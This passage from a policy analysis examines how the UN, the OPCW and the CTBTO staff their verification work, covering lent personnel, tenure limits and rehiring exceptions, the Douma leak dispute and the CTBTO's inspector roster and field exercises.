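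Singapore's representative called the growth in lent staff a symptom of the financial crisis and warned that restrictions would leave important work undone. The American representative, Karl Inderfurth, feared that budgeting for all the posts would end the use of gratis personnel. He also doubted that the UN could pay for the posts within its existing budget ceiling, which the United States would not agree to exceed.

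The defenders of lent staff had a good case in emergencies, because a tribunal with suspects in custody cannot wait a year for its investigators. But urgency could not justify lending staff for several years of routine work, and some supporters accepted that. Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, wanted lent staff only for temporary, very specialised work, and warned against letting them settle into permanent posts.

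### Which countries could lend

Mwakawago objected that a country could offer an officer only if it could afford to keep him in New York, though he said he was not questioning the integrity of the individuals or the motives of their governments. Developing countries had sent thousands of troops to peacekeeping operations, and the UN owed them millions of dollars for it, but they had few people in the department that ran those operations. Of the 34 countries lending staff to the department, 13 belonged to the Group of 77, and they held 32 of the 125 positions he counted. At the two tribunals, they held one position out of 63.

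Pakistan's representative concluded that the UN had in effect subcontracted some departments to a handful of states. By his count, 125 of the 143 military personnel in the peacekeeping department were on loan. Syria complained that lent staff held senior posts, especially in peacekeeping. The figures only partly support Syria's complaint. In March 1997, none of the 134 lent staff at peacekeeping headquarters had a director's grade, and 109 were in two middle grades. But staff in middle grades could still have a lot of responsibility, and the following year the head of the service that planned missions was on loan.

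One remedy was to help poorer countries lend people too. Donors had set up a trust fund to sponsor officers from developing countries, but by October 1996 it had paid for only four, from three countries. A lack of candidates was probably not the main obstacle, since many of these countries already had experienced officers in the field.

Critics also noticed that when the Secretariat asked lending governments for candidates for vacant paid posts, some said they would rather lend people. Pakistan asked what those governments' real motives were. Cuba accused certain states of using gratis personnel to infiltrate the Secretariat, influence its decisions and obtain sensitive information, but gave no example of a lent official doing this. A government might also prefer lending simply because it wanted its officers back.

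### Loyalty and influence

Waters, the president of the UN's staff unions, made the most direct argument about loyalty, saying that people would naturally be loyal to whoever paid them. She did not doubt the quality of lent staff or the donors' motives. Her point about incentives is still reasonable, although her members had an interest in the outcome because the UN was cutting staff while taking in free replacements.

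Turkey's representative rejected the concern about impartiality. He said that more than a million soldiers had served in UN peacekeeping while on their governments' payrolls, and asked why a small number of carefully selected officers would be less impartial. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because a soldier in a national contingent carries out a plan and everyone can see which country he comes from, while an officer at headquarters helps to write the plan, which the Secretariat presents as the work of an international staff. Turkey also pointed out that its officers answered to UN supervisors, and that the Secretary-General's Military Adviser sent Ankara yearly reports on their performance. These reports gave the officers a reason to do good work for the UN, but they also show that the officers' careers still depended on their own government.

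Lending staff to the UN gives governments an advantage even when nobody acts improperly. Inderfurth, listing the benefits of the system, said that lent staff gained an insight into the UN which they brought back to their own governments. An officer who has spent two years planning peacekeeping missions knows how the UN makes decisions and whom to call, and his government can use that knowledge after he returns. Governments that cannot afford to lend anyone do not get this advantage.

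For this reason, stricter oaths and better supervision might have reassured Waters, but they would not have addressed Mwakawago's complaint that rich countries had access to the UN's offices that poor countries lacked. A verification body that uses inspectors lent by governments could face the same complaint even if it never found a disloyal inspector.

### Resolution 51/243

The Assembly adopted resolution 51/243 without a vote on 15 September 1997. It laid down that gratis personnel were no substitute for staff recruited to approved posts, and that the Secretariat should not seek them for financial reasons. The United Nations' *Phasing out the use of gratis personnel in the Secretariat* (1997) sets out the two situations in which the Secretary-General could still accept type II personnel:

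- after the Assembly has approved a budget, to provide expertise that the UN does not have, for very specialised functions and for a limited and specified period;
- to provide temporary and urgent help with a new or expanded mandate, until the Assembly decides what resources the work needs.

The Secretary-General had to phase out everyone else in type II "expeditiously" and report to the Assembly every quarter on new arrivals. The resolution also dealt with the gap in the legal position by giving lent staff the same obligations as regular staff, including those in Article 100. According to a United Nations abstract of the text, the Secretariat also had to tell all member states when it needed lent staff and select them openly, from as many countries as possible.

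This compromise gave the critics most of what they wanted. The second exception met the European Union's point about emergencies, but it expires once the Assembly has decided on a budget. The first could be much wider, because the Secretary-General decides which functions are specialised enough to qualify. Cuba had expressed serious doubts about a similar exception in the Advisory Committee's proposals, fearing that it would give him full discretion. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Concludes Fifty-First Session* (1997), the Group of 77 explained its position after the adoption, stressing that member states now had to provide adequate resources for the mandates they approved.

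### How fast the numbers fell

The Secretary-General first planned to finish the phase-out by the end of 1999, because a sudden withdrawal would "seriously jeopardize" the peacekeeping department's work. In April 1998 Bernard Miyet, the department's head, promised to try to finish by the end of 1998 (United Nations, 1998). At the same meeting, the United States warned against moving too fast. The Assembly passed another resolution on gratis personnel, 52/234, in 1998 and eventually set a deadline of 28 February 1999.

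The United Nations' *Gratis personnel provided by Governments and other entities* (1998) gives these numbers of type II personnel:

| | 30 September 1997 | 30 September 1998 |
|---|---|---|
| Peacekeeping department | 133 | 100 |
| Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia | 52 | 14 |
| Tribunal for Rwanda | 8 | 12 |
| Humanitarian office | 84 | 2 |
| Other offices | 18 | 6 |
| **Total** | **295** | **134** |

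The total fell by 55 per cent in a year, but about half of the decrease was in the humanitarian office, where the Secretariat had decided to count lent relief specialists as type I. The office still relied on these specialists. Without that office, the fall was about 37 per cent. New people were still arriving under the two exceptions, including 23 between July and September 1998. Of the 134 who remained, 55 had served for two years or more, although their help was meant to be temporary.

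### What happened to the work

The Secretary-General asked for 106 paid posts to replace lent staff in the peacekeeping department. The Secretariat estimated that only about 36 of them needed serving military or police officers, according to a United Nations record of the request. In the 1997 debate, Inderfurth had defended lending partly by arguing that only serving officers had the necessary expertise, but by the Secretariat's estimate that was true of about a third of the posts.

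The Advisory Committee was not convinced that the UN needed all 106. The United Nations' *Support account for peacekeeping operations* (1998) explains that yearly peacekeeping spending had fallen from a peak of more than $3 billion to about $1 billion, and that the Secretariat had not provided proper figures on workload. In the spring of 1998 the committee recommended converting 34 positions for the time being. In June the Assembly approved 400 temporary posts for peacekeeping support, up from 346 but fewer than the 469 the Secretary-General had wanted. Even if all 54 additional posts had replaced lent staff, they would have covered only about half of the 106.

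Some member states had predicted that important work would be lost. Some of it may have been, but the shortfall could equally mean that the department had kept more people than it needed because they seemed free. While governments were lending the staff, nobody had to justify each position in a budget. Mselle's demand for full budgets forced the Secretariat to justify the positions, and it did so fairly poorly.

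The Yugoslavia tribunal wanted to hire its lent investigators and lawyers, who knew the cases and had become hard to replace after a sudden rise in the number of detainees. But the Assembly had recently imposed a cooling-off period that barred gratis personnel from UN posts for six months after their loan ended. This addressed complaints that governments were using loans to get their nationals into permanent jobs. The tribunal asked for an exemption, and the Secretary-General approved 17 exceptions, on the understanding that those concerned would compete with other applicants. Twelve had accepted jobs by November 1998. The rule made recruitment fairer, but without the exceptions the tribunal would have lost some of its most knowledgeable people.

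### The rules today

The two exceptions still apply. *Gratis personnel type II*, an online guide to the UN's rules, repeats them almost word for word, although the expertise now has to be "not readily available" in the UN, which is slightly looser than the 1997 wording. The practice has also continued, and the United Nations' *Composition of the Secretariat* (2025) includes type II personnel in its figures for 2022 and 2023.

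The limits never formally covered UNSCOM. From May 1997 the Secretariat left staff lent to UNSCOM out of the type II figures because the Assembly did not approve UNSCOM's budget, and it later listed them under type I. UNSCOM had 109 such staff in September 1997 and 18 a year later, after Iraq had stopped disarmament inspections. The current definition of type II still excludes people provided under an arrangement reported to the Security Council on 18 April 1991, evidently the one for UNSCOM. The Amorim panel, when it applied UN policy to the Iraq inspectors in 1999, was therefore extending it to a body that the Secretariat had treated as exempt.

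## The OPCW: directly hired inspectors who must leave after seven years

The UN came to depend on lent staff and then had to write rules to limit their use. The OPCW has avoided that problem with its inspectors by hiring and paying them itself since it opened in 1997. But it makes nearly all its professional staff leave after seven years, so it keeps losing experts, as a body that borrows them does.

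### Hiring and training

Candidates apply by answering a vacancy notice. One OPCW notice, for a start in October 2023, offered mid-grade inspectors an estimated $8,228 a month. A notice for another professional post at the OPCW gives the usual terms: a two-year contract, six months' probation and a seven-year limit on total service. The OPCW's staff regulations (2018) bar staff from taking money from a government or anyone else outside the organisation unless the Director-General, who heads it, approves. He may do so only in exceptional cases. This is slightly looser than the CTBTO's absolute ban on payments from governments.

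New inspectors join the OPCW in groups, each identified by a letter. The 11 members of Group W joined in September 2024, as Group Q was leaving. They began with 12 weeks of compulsory training, according to the OPCW's annual report for 2024 (2025). Inspectors must then keep renewing their qualifications. The OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025) describes courses in Slovakia and Serbia on working safely around real chemical warfare agents, an exercise in setting up a mobile laboratory in the Czech Republic, and breathing-apparatus training with the fire brigade in Rotterdam. Inspectors also learn to interview witnesses and negotiate with officials.

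A chemist from industry will know little of this on arrival, so new recruits carry out few inspections in their first months. The OPCW has to pay to train a new inspector for each post at least every seven years, whereas an organisation that kept its inspectors for 20 years would pay only once in that time.

Of the 229 inspections in 2024, 200 were at industrial sites. The other 29 concerned chemical weapons, mainly old or abandoned ones. Missions outside these routine inspections, such as those in Syria, took up 820 of the 3,530 total inspector days. The inspectorate therefore needs both people who understand modern chemical plants and people who can recognise a corroded shell from the 1940s.

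### Where the limit came from

The member states adopted the seven-year limit in July 1999 as part of the staff regulations. According to CBW Events, which follows meetings on the chemical and biological weapons treaties, the stated purpose was to prevent the OPCW from becoming a career organisation. The limit does not apply to support or language staff.

The seven-year limit appealed to governments for understandable reasons. Officials who must leave have little time to become entrenched, and their replacements bring more recent experience from industry or the laboratory. The Chemical Weapons Convention also requires the OPCW to hire the most competent people, with due regard to recruiting from as many countries as possible. Regular vacancies give countries with few nationals on the staff a chance to fill more posts. The CTBTO has a similar limit.

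The limit also makes it easier to change the staff's mix of skills. The last declared stockpile of chemical weapons was destroyed in July 2023, and the OPCW now wants more people who know about artificial intelligence, data science and biochemistry. It can hire them as other specialists' contracts run out, without dismissing anyone.

But removing entrenched officials reduces inspectors' independence, because those who must leave will need new jobs, possibly at the chemical companies they have been inspecting.

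Member states began making exceptions early. In 2003 they decided that an average of one seventh of the staff subject to the limit should leave each year, the rate if everyone stays for the full term. The same decision allowed the Director-General to keep some people longer, so that the departures would not damage the OPCW's finances or work. OPCW's *Future Implementation of the Tenure Policy*, a decision from 2006, set this power to expire on 29 April 2012. That was also the final deadline for destroying all declared chemical weapons, so states presumably expected to need fewer experienced staff afterwards. By late 2011 it was clear that the United States and Russia would miss the deadline, and the OPCW (2011) amended the exception again. Both decisions described the exception as "a one-time measure, which does not set a precedent for the future".

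### What the OPCW still borrows

The OPCW employs its inspectors but still depends on governments for a good deal of expertise, most of which they provide in ways other than lending staff.

The clearest example is sample analysis. The OPCW tests laboratories around the world every year and authorises those that pass to analyse samples for it. Many of these laboratories belong to governments. At the end of 2024, 30 laboratories in 25 countries could handle environmental samples, and 18 in 14 countries could handle samples from people's bodies. When Ukraine asked for help that year with a suspected chemical attack, it gave an OPCW team a grenade shell and two soil samples from a trench. The OPCW sent them to two laboratories, which separately found CS, a type of tear gas.

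False reports are much easier to catch under this arrangement than they would be with a borrowed chemist. If a government laboratory reports a false result, the second laboratory will probably contradict it. But if a lent inspector writes a misleading note about a conversation at a factory, nobody can repeat the conversation to check it.

Governments also provide training. In 2024 the United Kingdom supported a mock inspection for Group W and sponsored a course in diplomatic skills, the United States helped teach staff how to handle hazardous waste, and Germany hosted a course on working in dangerous places. The inspectors stay on the OPCW's payroll during this training. A sponsoring government may influence how they think about the job but has no say over their pay or promotion.

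Special missions need more outside help. The Convention's procedures for suspected cheating are challenge inspections and investigations of alleged use. For an investigation of alleged use, the Director-General may add outside experts to the team from a list. No state has ever requested either procedure. The OPCW has instead sent ad hoc teams to Syria, Iraq, Ukraine, Malaysia, Germany and the United Kingdom.

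The largest of these operations is in Syria, whose government fell in December 2024 without having fully declared its chemical weapons. According to the OPCW's *Medium-Term Plan of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons 2025–2028* (2025), the organisation will have to rely on member states for extra money, equipment and people there. The OPCW has set up an Office of Special Missions with a small core staff, and it plans to strengthen the workforce for such missions partly by rehiring former employees. They suit this work because they already know the procedures and can return as OPCW staff without any government paying them. But there are not many of them, and they had to leave in the first place because of the OPCW's own seven-year limit.

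### The departures of 2023

In 2023, 35 inspectors, including 21 team leaders, reached the seven-year limit. That was more than three times the number who joined in Group W in 2024.

In *Rehiring of Inspectors* (2022), a decision taken the previous November, OPCW member states correctly counted the 21 team leaders who were about to leave and predicted a shortage of experienced inspectors in 2023 and 2024. The OPCW would normally have promoted junior inspectors to replace them, but the pandemic had kept many of the juniors at home.

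| | 2015–2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industry inspections | 241 a year | 82 | 80 | 160 | 196 | 200 |
| Of which with sampling and analysis | 6 to 11 a year | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 6 |

Someone who became an inspector in January 2020 spent their first three years at the OPCW while it did less than half its usual number of industry inspections. Sampling was worst affected. Only two industry inspections involved it between 2020 and 2023, so most juniors cannot have practised it at a working plant. The pandemic would have interrupted training in any organisation, but a permanent inspectorate could have waited for its juniors to catch up, whereas at the OPCW the lost years counted towards the seven-year limit.

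The limit also tends to make such waves recur. The 35 presumably joined around 2016. If the OPCW replaced most of them quickly, many of the replacements will reach the limit around 2030.

The large stockpiles are gone, so new inspectors can no longer learn to verify their destruction by watching it happen. Anyone who joined before the last large stockpile was destroyed in July 2023 will have to leave by July 2030, unless the OPCW makes an exception. Smaller operations continue, especially in China, where Japan is destroying weapons it abandoned there during the Second World War. But the OPCW may still need the departing inspectors' experience, because Syria's programme still has to be found, declared and destroyed, and another country with a stockpile could join the treaty.

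The OPCW wants to be the world's repository of knowledge about chemical weapons verification, but it has already had to relearn some of it from outsiders. In September 2024 it invited 16 outside experts to a workshop on inspecting former chemical weapons factories. The next month it held a field exercise with the United States to practise verification activities that nobody had carried out for over ten years. Inspectors can stay for at most seven years, so hardly any serving inspector can have done these activities before.

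The OPCW tries to preserve what its staff know. Departing inspectors pass on their experience in sessions, and the inspectorate stores the results in a digital archive. In 2023 the Director-General told member states that developing, preserving and transferring knowledge was "the first priority" (OPCW, 2023). But an archive is better at preserving procedures and site histories than judgement, such as a team leader's sense of whether a plant manager's delay is suspicious or innocent.

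The effect on the quality of inspections is hard to measure. The OPCW's staff complained again in July 2025 that the seven-year limit makes it hard to keep the right mix of specialities, plan for successors and stay ready for special missions. They know the work well, but they also have an interest in longer contracts, and they did not point to an inspection that had gone wrong. The inspectorate completed all 200 industry inspections planned for 2024, though that was still 41 fewer than the pre-pandemic level. There is good evidence that the OPCW lost a lot of experience, but much weaker evidence that it missed a violation as a result.

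### Three ways around the limit

The member states have never abolished the seven-year limit. Since 2014 they have added three separate exceptions.

| First agreed | Who benefits | Maximum extra time | Maximum number |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2014 | Former inspectors | Three years | 20% of inspector posts |
| November 2023 | Current staff | Three years, one year at a time | 10 posts |
| March 2025 | Former staff | Seven years, once only | 20 posts |

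The first exception lets the Director-General rehire former inspectors when no other qualified candidate with relevant experience is available. The OPCW's *Rehiring of Inspectors* (2014) required them to have been away for a full year. The states insisted that this was exceptional and set no precedent for most other categories of staff.

The states nonetheless renewed the rehiring rule in 2017, 2019, 2022 and 2024, and relaxed it slightly along the way. OPCW's *Rehiring of Inspectors* (2024) still requires a break between contracts but no longer specifies its length. In 2014 rehired people could make up at most 20 per cent of the inspectors working at the OPCW. In the 2024 version the limit is 20 per cent of authorised posts, which allows more rehiring when some posts are vacant. The rule has become stricter in one respect, since the Director-General must now also consider whether he could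 fill a post by promoting someone.

The OPCW wants rehired inspectors to teach as well as inspect. In *Inspector (P-4) Rehire*, a vacancy notice for a two-year contract, the OPCW asks for the ability to lecture at training courses. Another rehiring notice required at least six years' previous service in the inspectorate, so it was aimed at people who had used up most or all of their seven years. They still had to serve six months' probation. Under the 2024 decision, the Director-General is asked to have rehired inspectors mentor colleagues and contribute to technical databases, and to report on how much knowledge they pass on. By 2025 the OPCW's staff credited rehiring with a "noticeable positive impact", mainly because rehired inspectors shared their knowledge.

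Three years is a short time to do all this. Under this scheme, a rehired inspector solves the shortage for a while and then leaves for good. Whether the shortage returns depends on how quickly the juniors learn.

The second exception is for staff who have not yet left. In November 2023 the states allowed the Director-General to extend contracts beyond seven years, one year at a time, in up to ten posts across the whole organisation. They limited this to exceptional cases in which a particular function or project needs continuity, and to staff with excellent evaluations (OPCW, 2023). Extending contracts is more efficient than rehiring because nobody has to leave and come back. But ten posts would have covered fewer than half of the 21 team leaders who reached their limit that year.

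The third and most generous exception came in March 2025. The Director-General can now open certain posts to former staff of any kind, who compete with other candidates and can serve another seven years. Under the decision (OPCW, 2025), they should normally have spent at least three years away, although he can waive this if the work requires it. Nobody can return in this way twice, and no more than 20 people may hold such posts at a time. A chemist could therefore work at the OPCW for 14 years with several years in industry in between, which might even be better for her skills than 14 years without a break.

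States were due to review the rehiring of inspectors at their annual conference in 2026, which opened in The Hague on 23 November, according to Times of Oman's *Oman participates in Conference of States Parties* (2026). All four earlier reviews had led to renewal. If states had refused this time, some inspectors could still have been rehired under the March 2025 scheme, which also covers them and is due for review in 2027.

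### Which countries get the vacancies

States took more than a year longer to agree on the third exception than on the second, because of a dispute about nationality. In 2023 two ambassadors, Susannah Gordon of New Zealand and Elizabeth Ward Neiman of Panama, led five meetings on changing the limit. According to their *Report by the Co-Facilitators on the Tenure Policy* (2023), the vast majority of delegations supported modest changes. Agreement was growing on one-year extensions, but some delegations would not accept a general right to rehire former staff. They feared it would further disadvantage under-represented regions, and they pointed out that the OPCW could already rehire inspectors. The ambassadors dropped the rehiring proposal so that the extensions could go through.

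The objection makes sense if one sees the limit as a way to create vacancies. The number of posts is roughly fixed, so a country with few nationals at the OPCW can gain one only when somebody else leaves. Former staff come from the countries that did well in earlier recruitment, and having done the job is the best qualification for it. If they can reapply, they will often be hired, and the old distribution of nationalities will last longer.

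New applicants from some countries would be at a disadvantage even if the OPCW rehired no one. An inspector of chemical plants should have worked in one, or at least know the industry well. At the end of 2024 only 80 of the Convention's 193 member states had declared industrial facilities of the kind the OPCW inspects, so a chemist from one of the other 113 has fewer chances to get that experience at home. Since 2014 the decisions on rehiring inspectors have therefore asked the OPCW to train potential applicants from countries with little or no chemical industry, for example through its Associate Programme.

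However, a vacancy does not guarantee a wider range of nationalities. If the OPCW needs an experienced team leader immediately and cannot rehire one, it may appoint another candidate from a country with a large chemical industry. Rehiring can also benefit former inspectors from under-represented countries. Supporters of the 2025 decision argued that it would enlarge the pool of qualified applicants.

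The compromise requires former staff to compete for their posts and limits their number to 20. It also requires yearly reports on how the policy affects the range of nationalities. The reports should eventually show who was right, but probably not very clearly, because in 2023 states adopted a separate plan to improve geographical representation, which will affect the same figures.

In the UN debates of 1997, poorer countries objected that only rich ones could afford to lend staff. The OPCW removed that obstacle by paying its own inspectors, but countries whose nationals already had the right experience still had an advantage, so direct hiring does not guarantee a diverse inspectorate.

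### The Douma leaks

The most public test of OPCW inspectors' loyalty came after an attack in April 2018 that killed more than 40 people in Douma, near Damascus. The OPCW's Fact-Finding Mission, which investigated reports of chemical attacks in Syria, concluded in March 2019 that there were reasonable grounds to believe that someone had used a toxic chemical, probably chlorine, as a weapon.

Two months later a group of British academics published an internal assessment by an OPCW engineer, Ian Henderson. It suggested that somebody had probably placed two gas cylinders at the scene by hand, which would have made it less likely that the Syrian air force was responsible. In November 2019 WikiLeaks published an email in which another inspector, Brendan Whelan, complained that a draft report misrepresented the team's findings.

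The results of the OPCW's inquiry into the leaks, published in February 2020, include the two men's employment history. Henderson worked for the OPCW from 1997 to 2005 and Whelan from 1998 to 2011, so both stayed for more than seven years, and both rose to team leader. Henderson worked there again from 2016 to 2019 and Whelan from 2015 to 2018. These dates suggest that both returned under the 2014 rehiring scheme, which had a three-year limit.

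The inquiry found that both men had broken their duty of confidentiality. The Director-General, Fernando Arias, said they were not whistle-blowers but people who could not accept that the evidence did not support their views. According to the OPCW, Henderson assisted the Fact-Finding Mission but was never a member of it. Whelan was a member but stayed at the command post in Damascus because he had not completed the training he needed to go to Douma. Much of the analysis took place after he left the organisation.

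Both men disputed this. Henderson said he had been part of the mission and had examined the cylinders in Douma himself. Whelan said he had played a leading part in drafting the original interim report, and that managers had changed its meaning. In January 2023, a separate OPCW team with a mandate to identify perpetrators supported the official account of the attack, finding reasonable grounds to believe that a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped the cylinders.

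Direct employment did not keep the dispute inside the organisation. But its main purpose is to protect inspectors from governments, and the inquiry did not accuse either man of working for one. Russia, Syria's ally, made use of the affair in January 2020 by arranging an informal meeting of Security Council members, at which Henderson spoke by video. This does not show that Russia had directed his dissent.

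It is also unclear what loyalty required. In the OPCW's view, a loyal inspector keeps its documents secret and accepts that it has weighed his opinion. Henderson and Whelan thought they were defending the OPCW's scientific standards against its managers. A contract that settles who pays an inspector does not resolve that disagreement.

The terms of their second contracts may have mattered more than who employed them. A rehired inspector knew he would have to leave within three years and, under the rules at the time, had little hope of returning. He therefore had less reason to please his superiors. This is good if his superiors are wrong, but it also weakens one of the usual restraints on an employee who is wrong himself. The OPCW could no longer dismiss either man by the time it announced its findings.

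Seconded inspectors might have behaved differently, though not necessarily better. A seconded inspector who thinks his team has reached the wrong conclusion can quietly tell his own ministry, and other governments may never hear of it. That would have spared the OPCW some embarrassment, but it would have been closer to what the rule against government instructions was meant to prevent.

A better remedy is to give dissenting inspectors a proper way to record their disagreement. The Convention allows inspectors to attach differing observations to the report of an ordinary inspection. The Fact-Finding Mission worked under separate, ad hoc arrangements, and its published report on Douma had no such attachment. If the report had included Henderson's assessment and the reasons for rejecting it, governments could have judged the argument themselves, and the leak would have revealed much less.

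## The CTBTO: short-term staff and a roster for inspections

Unlike the OPCW, the CTBTO has never carried out an inspection, because its treaty is not in force. The CTBTO's *Background Document by the Provisional Technical Secretariat of the Preparatory Commission* (2025) lists 178 ratifications, but the treaty still lacks nine of the 44 it needs from a specified group of states that had nuclear reactors in the 1990s. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States have signed but not ratified, Russia remains a signatory but withdrew its ratification in 2023, and India, North Korea and Pakistan have not signed.

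The Preparatory Commission's employees in Vienna, all on limited-term contracts, run the monitoring network. They also train a roster of outsiders for inspections, which no state can request until the treaty enters into force.

### The staff in Vienna

At the end of 2025 the CTBTO had 325 staff on fixed-term contracts, 221 of them professionals, according to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026). The data centre had 103 of them, the division that looks after the detectors 78, and the on-site inspection division only 33. The member states kept the 2026 budget at the 2025 figure of about $139.3 million, with no allowance for inflation. They have also become slower to pay. By the end of 2025 they had paid about 84 per cent of that year's dues, down from about 94 per cent a year earlier. According to Mayhew and Höfter, some states argue that the CTBTO should not fully maintain the detectors until the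 treaty is in force.

Local operators in the host countries, often national institutes, keep many of the detectors running. A government could tell its operator to hide a signal, but the CTBTO authenticates the data, and many stations usually record the same explosion. Twenty-two seismic stations helped locate North Korea's first nuclear test in 2006, and 189 helped locate its much larger sixth test in 2017. A single dishonest operator could hardly have hidden either test. The network can therefore rely on people who work for governments more safely than an inspection team can. The OPCW can use government laboratories for much the same reason.

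### A seven-year limit by directive

Like the OPCW, the CTBTO makes its professional staff leave after seven years. Abe (2007) explains how this came about in *国際機構における職員任期政策と職員の身分保障問題*, a Japanese study of the limits at both organisations. By April 1998 the member states agreed that nobody should have a permanent post, but they disagreed about how long people could stay. Some also insisted that the staff regulations explicitly call the CTBTO a non-career organisation. That August the states adopted the regulations without settling either point, and the Executive Secretary then dealt with both in an administrative directive. The version of 8 July 1999, which applied to about 190 people, provided for a first contract of normally three years and two renewals of two years each, with a maximum of seven years in total.

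The OPCW's member states set its limit in staff regulations, whereas the head of the CTBTO set that organisation's limit by order. The order soon led to a legal dispute. An employee identified in the judgment as A.V. had joined in March 1997 on a contract that, by 2003, ran until April 2004. That year the CTBTO refused to renew it again because of the seven-year limit. A.V. complained to the Administrative Tribunal of the International Labour Organization, which hears staff disputes for many international bodies.

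In February 2004 the tribunal ruled that the limit was compatible with the staff regulations, and that the CTBTO could count years worked before the directive existed. But it set aside the decision on A.V. because the contract did not mention the limit, and it also found that the CTBTO had not followed due process. It left the length of any extension to the Executive Secretary. Abe agreed with the tribunal about the contract but thought it had dismissed the complaint about retroactivity too easily, since people who joined in 1997 had faced no limit on renewals. A new organisation could avoid such disputes by putting the limit in its contracts from the start.

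The limit still applies. When the CTBTO (2026) readvertised the post of head of human resources, it gave seven years as the maximum length of service and put "particular emphasis on effective succession planning".

If every professional stayed for the full seven years, about 32 of the 221 would leave each year. The CTBTO seems to replace people quickly, since fewer than 5 per cent of its fixed-term posts were vacant on average in 2025. But the low vacancy rate is weak evidence about how much knowledge is lost, because a post counts as filled on the new person's first day.

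### Temporary and state-funded staff

The CTBTO has several ways to bring in people for shorter periods. Short-term appointments can last up to 729 days. Consultants, who are not staff members, can work for at most 130 days in total. States can also provide cost-free experts and junior officers.

Because the CTBTO pays its regular staff itself, it relies much less on state-funded people than UNSCOM did, but a few of them may still do sensitive work. Early in 2025 Canada agreed to give the inspection division two gamma-radiation imagers and to cover the staff costs of an officer who manages geospatial information. In the exercises, inspectors use a geospatial system to decide where to search, plan each trip and store what they find. During a real inspection, whoever ran that system could see nearly everything the team knew, so a donor's influence would matter more in that job than in most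 jobs at the data centre.

### From nomination to inspection

The inspectors themselves would come from the roster. The *Protocol to the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* explains how it will work once the treaty is in force:

1. **Nomination.** Each state has 30 days to propose people with relevant expertise.
2. **Objections.** The organisation sends out the first list within 60 days of the treaty's entry into force, and a state that stays silent for 30 days has accepted everyone on it.
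3. **Training.** The organisation trains everyone on the list.
4. **Selection.** The Director-General, as the head of the organisation will then be called, picks the team. No more than 40 members may be in the country at once, except during drilling.

A state can also object later to an inspector it has already accepted, but the objection takes effect only after 30 days. Once a state has received notice of an inspection, it cannot remove anyone from the inspection team. If a state refuses so many inspectors that the organisation struggles to find enough, the Director-General takes the problem to the Executive Council, a body of 51 member states. A government can therefore reject people it distrusts before an inspection is called, but it would find it hard to use objections to delay an inspection after a suspicious explosion.

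The deadlines after a request are tight. Under the treaty text (CTBTO, 2023), the Council has 96 hours to decide, and at least 30 of its members must vote in favour. The team must reach the country within six days of the request. It can then search an area of up to 1,000 square kilometres for up to 60 days, which the Council can extend by up to 70 days. To save time, inspectors can apply for multiple-entry visas as soon as states have accepted the list. The *Protocol to the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty (Continued)* requires states to issue these visas within 48 hours.

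Under the ban on nationals of the requesting and inspected states, if the United States asked for an inspection in Russia, the team would have no American or Russian members. The organisation would lose a lot of expertise, because the United States and the Soviet Union carried out most of the world's nuclear tests, but nobody could accuse an American inspector of inventing evidence against Russia. The ban does not cover the requesting state's allies, so a British inspector could still go unless Russia had objected to that person in advance. The requesting state can also send an observer if the inspected state agrees.

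No state has yet used this procedure. The CTBTO calls its trainees "surrogate inspectors" because there can be no real inspectors until the treaty enters into force. States cannot formally refuse them before then, but states have used similar rights to refuse IAEA inspectors. The CTBTO may therefore spend years training someone who then cannot work in the countries where an inspection is most likely.

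### Training the surrogates

The CTBTO ran three training cycles between 2007 and 2021. In 2022 it replaced them with a continuous programme that trains new nominees and refreshes the skills of people already on the roster. In August 2025 it put the roster at about 240 people. The annual report's count for that year was 140 people from the three earlier cycles and 96 trainees in the new programme, so about two in five were fairly new. They came from 74 of the treaty's 187 signatory states.

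The 140 are those who have stayed on the roster. The annual report does not say how many people trained in the three cycles and later dropped out, which would be a better measure of retention.

To stay on the roster, surrogate inspectors must keep their skills current and stay physically fit, and their government must not withdraw their nomination. At the end of 2025 the CTBTO suspended everyone's active status until they passed two timed online tests. The tests are an inexpensive way to find out who has lost interest or forgotten the procedures, but they cannot show whether someone can still set up a detector in the desert or handle an uncooperative official.

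Practical training reaches fewer people. In 2025, experts from member states had 122 places across the main courses in Vienna and nearby Seibersdorf, the equipment sessions and a field test in Slovakia. Some people probably took more than one place, so about half of the surrogates, and perhaps more, had no such training that year.

### What the large exercises test

The closest thing to a real inspection is an Integrated Field Exercise, in which a team searches a large area for signs of an imaginary nuclear test. The CTBTO has held three, in Kazakhstan in 2008, Jordan in 2014 and Namibia in 2026. In Jordan the team tried almost all the inspection techniques the treaty permits. The exercise was good evidence that specialists with other employers could work together in the field, at least after long preparation.

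The CTBTO prepared for the third exercise with several smaller ones, the last of them in the mountains of Hungary in 2024. The Hungarian exercise exposed problems with logistics, communications, safety and the use of some techniques. Sri Lanka was going to host the third exercise in 2025 but withdrew that February, so the CTBTO had to postpone it by a year.

Xinhua's *Namibia hosts first African nuclear test verification exercise* (2026) dates the exercise to 10 October to 20 November and puts the number of participants at about 250, including surrogate inspectors, CTBTO staff, national experts and outside evaluators. The CTBTO sent about 150 tonnes of equipment by sea and air. *N$150m nuclear field exercise kicks off in Erongo* (Hartman, 2026) reports that the exercise cost 150 million Namibian dollars and that the teams searched about 900 square kilometres, close to the maximum for a real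 inspection. A proper evaluation will probably take some months.

Oleg Rozhkov, who directs the inspection division, said the scenario would be "as close to a real on-site inspection as possible", according to Scoop's *Namibia To Host CTBTO's Integrated Field Exercise In 2026*. The fieldwork may fit that description, but the preparations did not. The CTBTO was coaching the chosen team leaders and their deputies in July 2025, 15 months before the exercise began. In a real inspection, the whole team would have to arrive within six days of the request. An exercise with a fixed date cannot show how many surrogates could leave their jobs at short notice. The CTBTO could find out more by asking everyone on the roster, on a random Monday, whether they could fly out by Friday.

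The 12 years between the second and third exercises were also longer than the normal seven-year limit on staff service. Anyone who worked on the Jordan exercise under that limit had to leave by 2021, so the professionals who organised the Namibian exercise had to rely on written records and on people from outside the secretariat, unless the CTBTO had made exceptions or rehired someone.

The roster has no such time limit, so someone who trained in the first cycle can still be on it if they meet the conditions. In November 2025 the CTBTO had some roster members help teach a course so that newer trainees could learn from earlier ones. The part-time inspectors may therefore remember more about Jordan than the full-time staff do, even though the secretariat is permanent and the inspectors are outsiders.

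### The case for a roster

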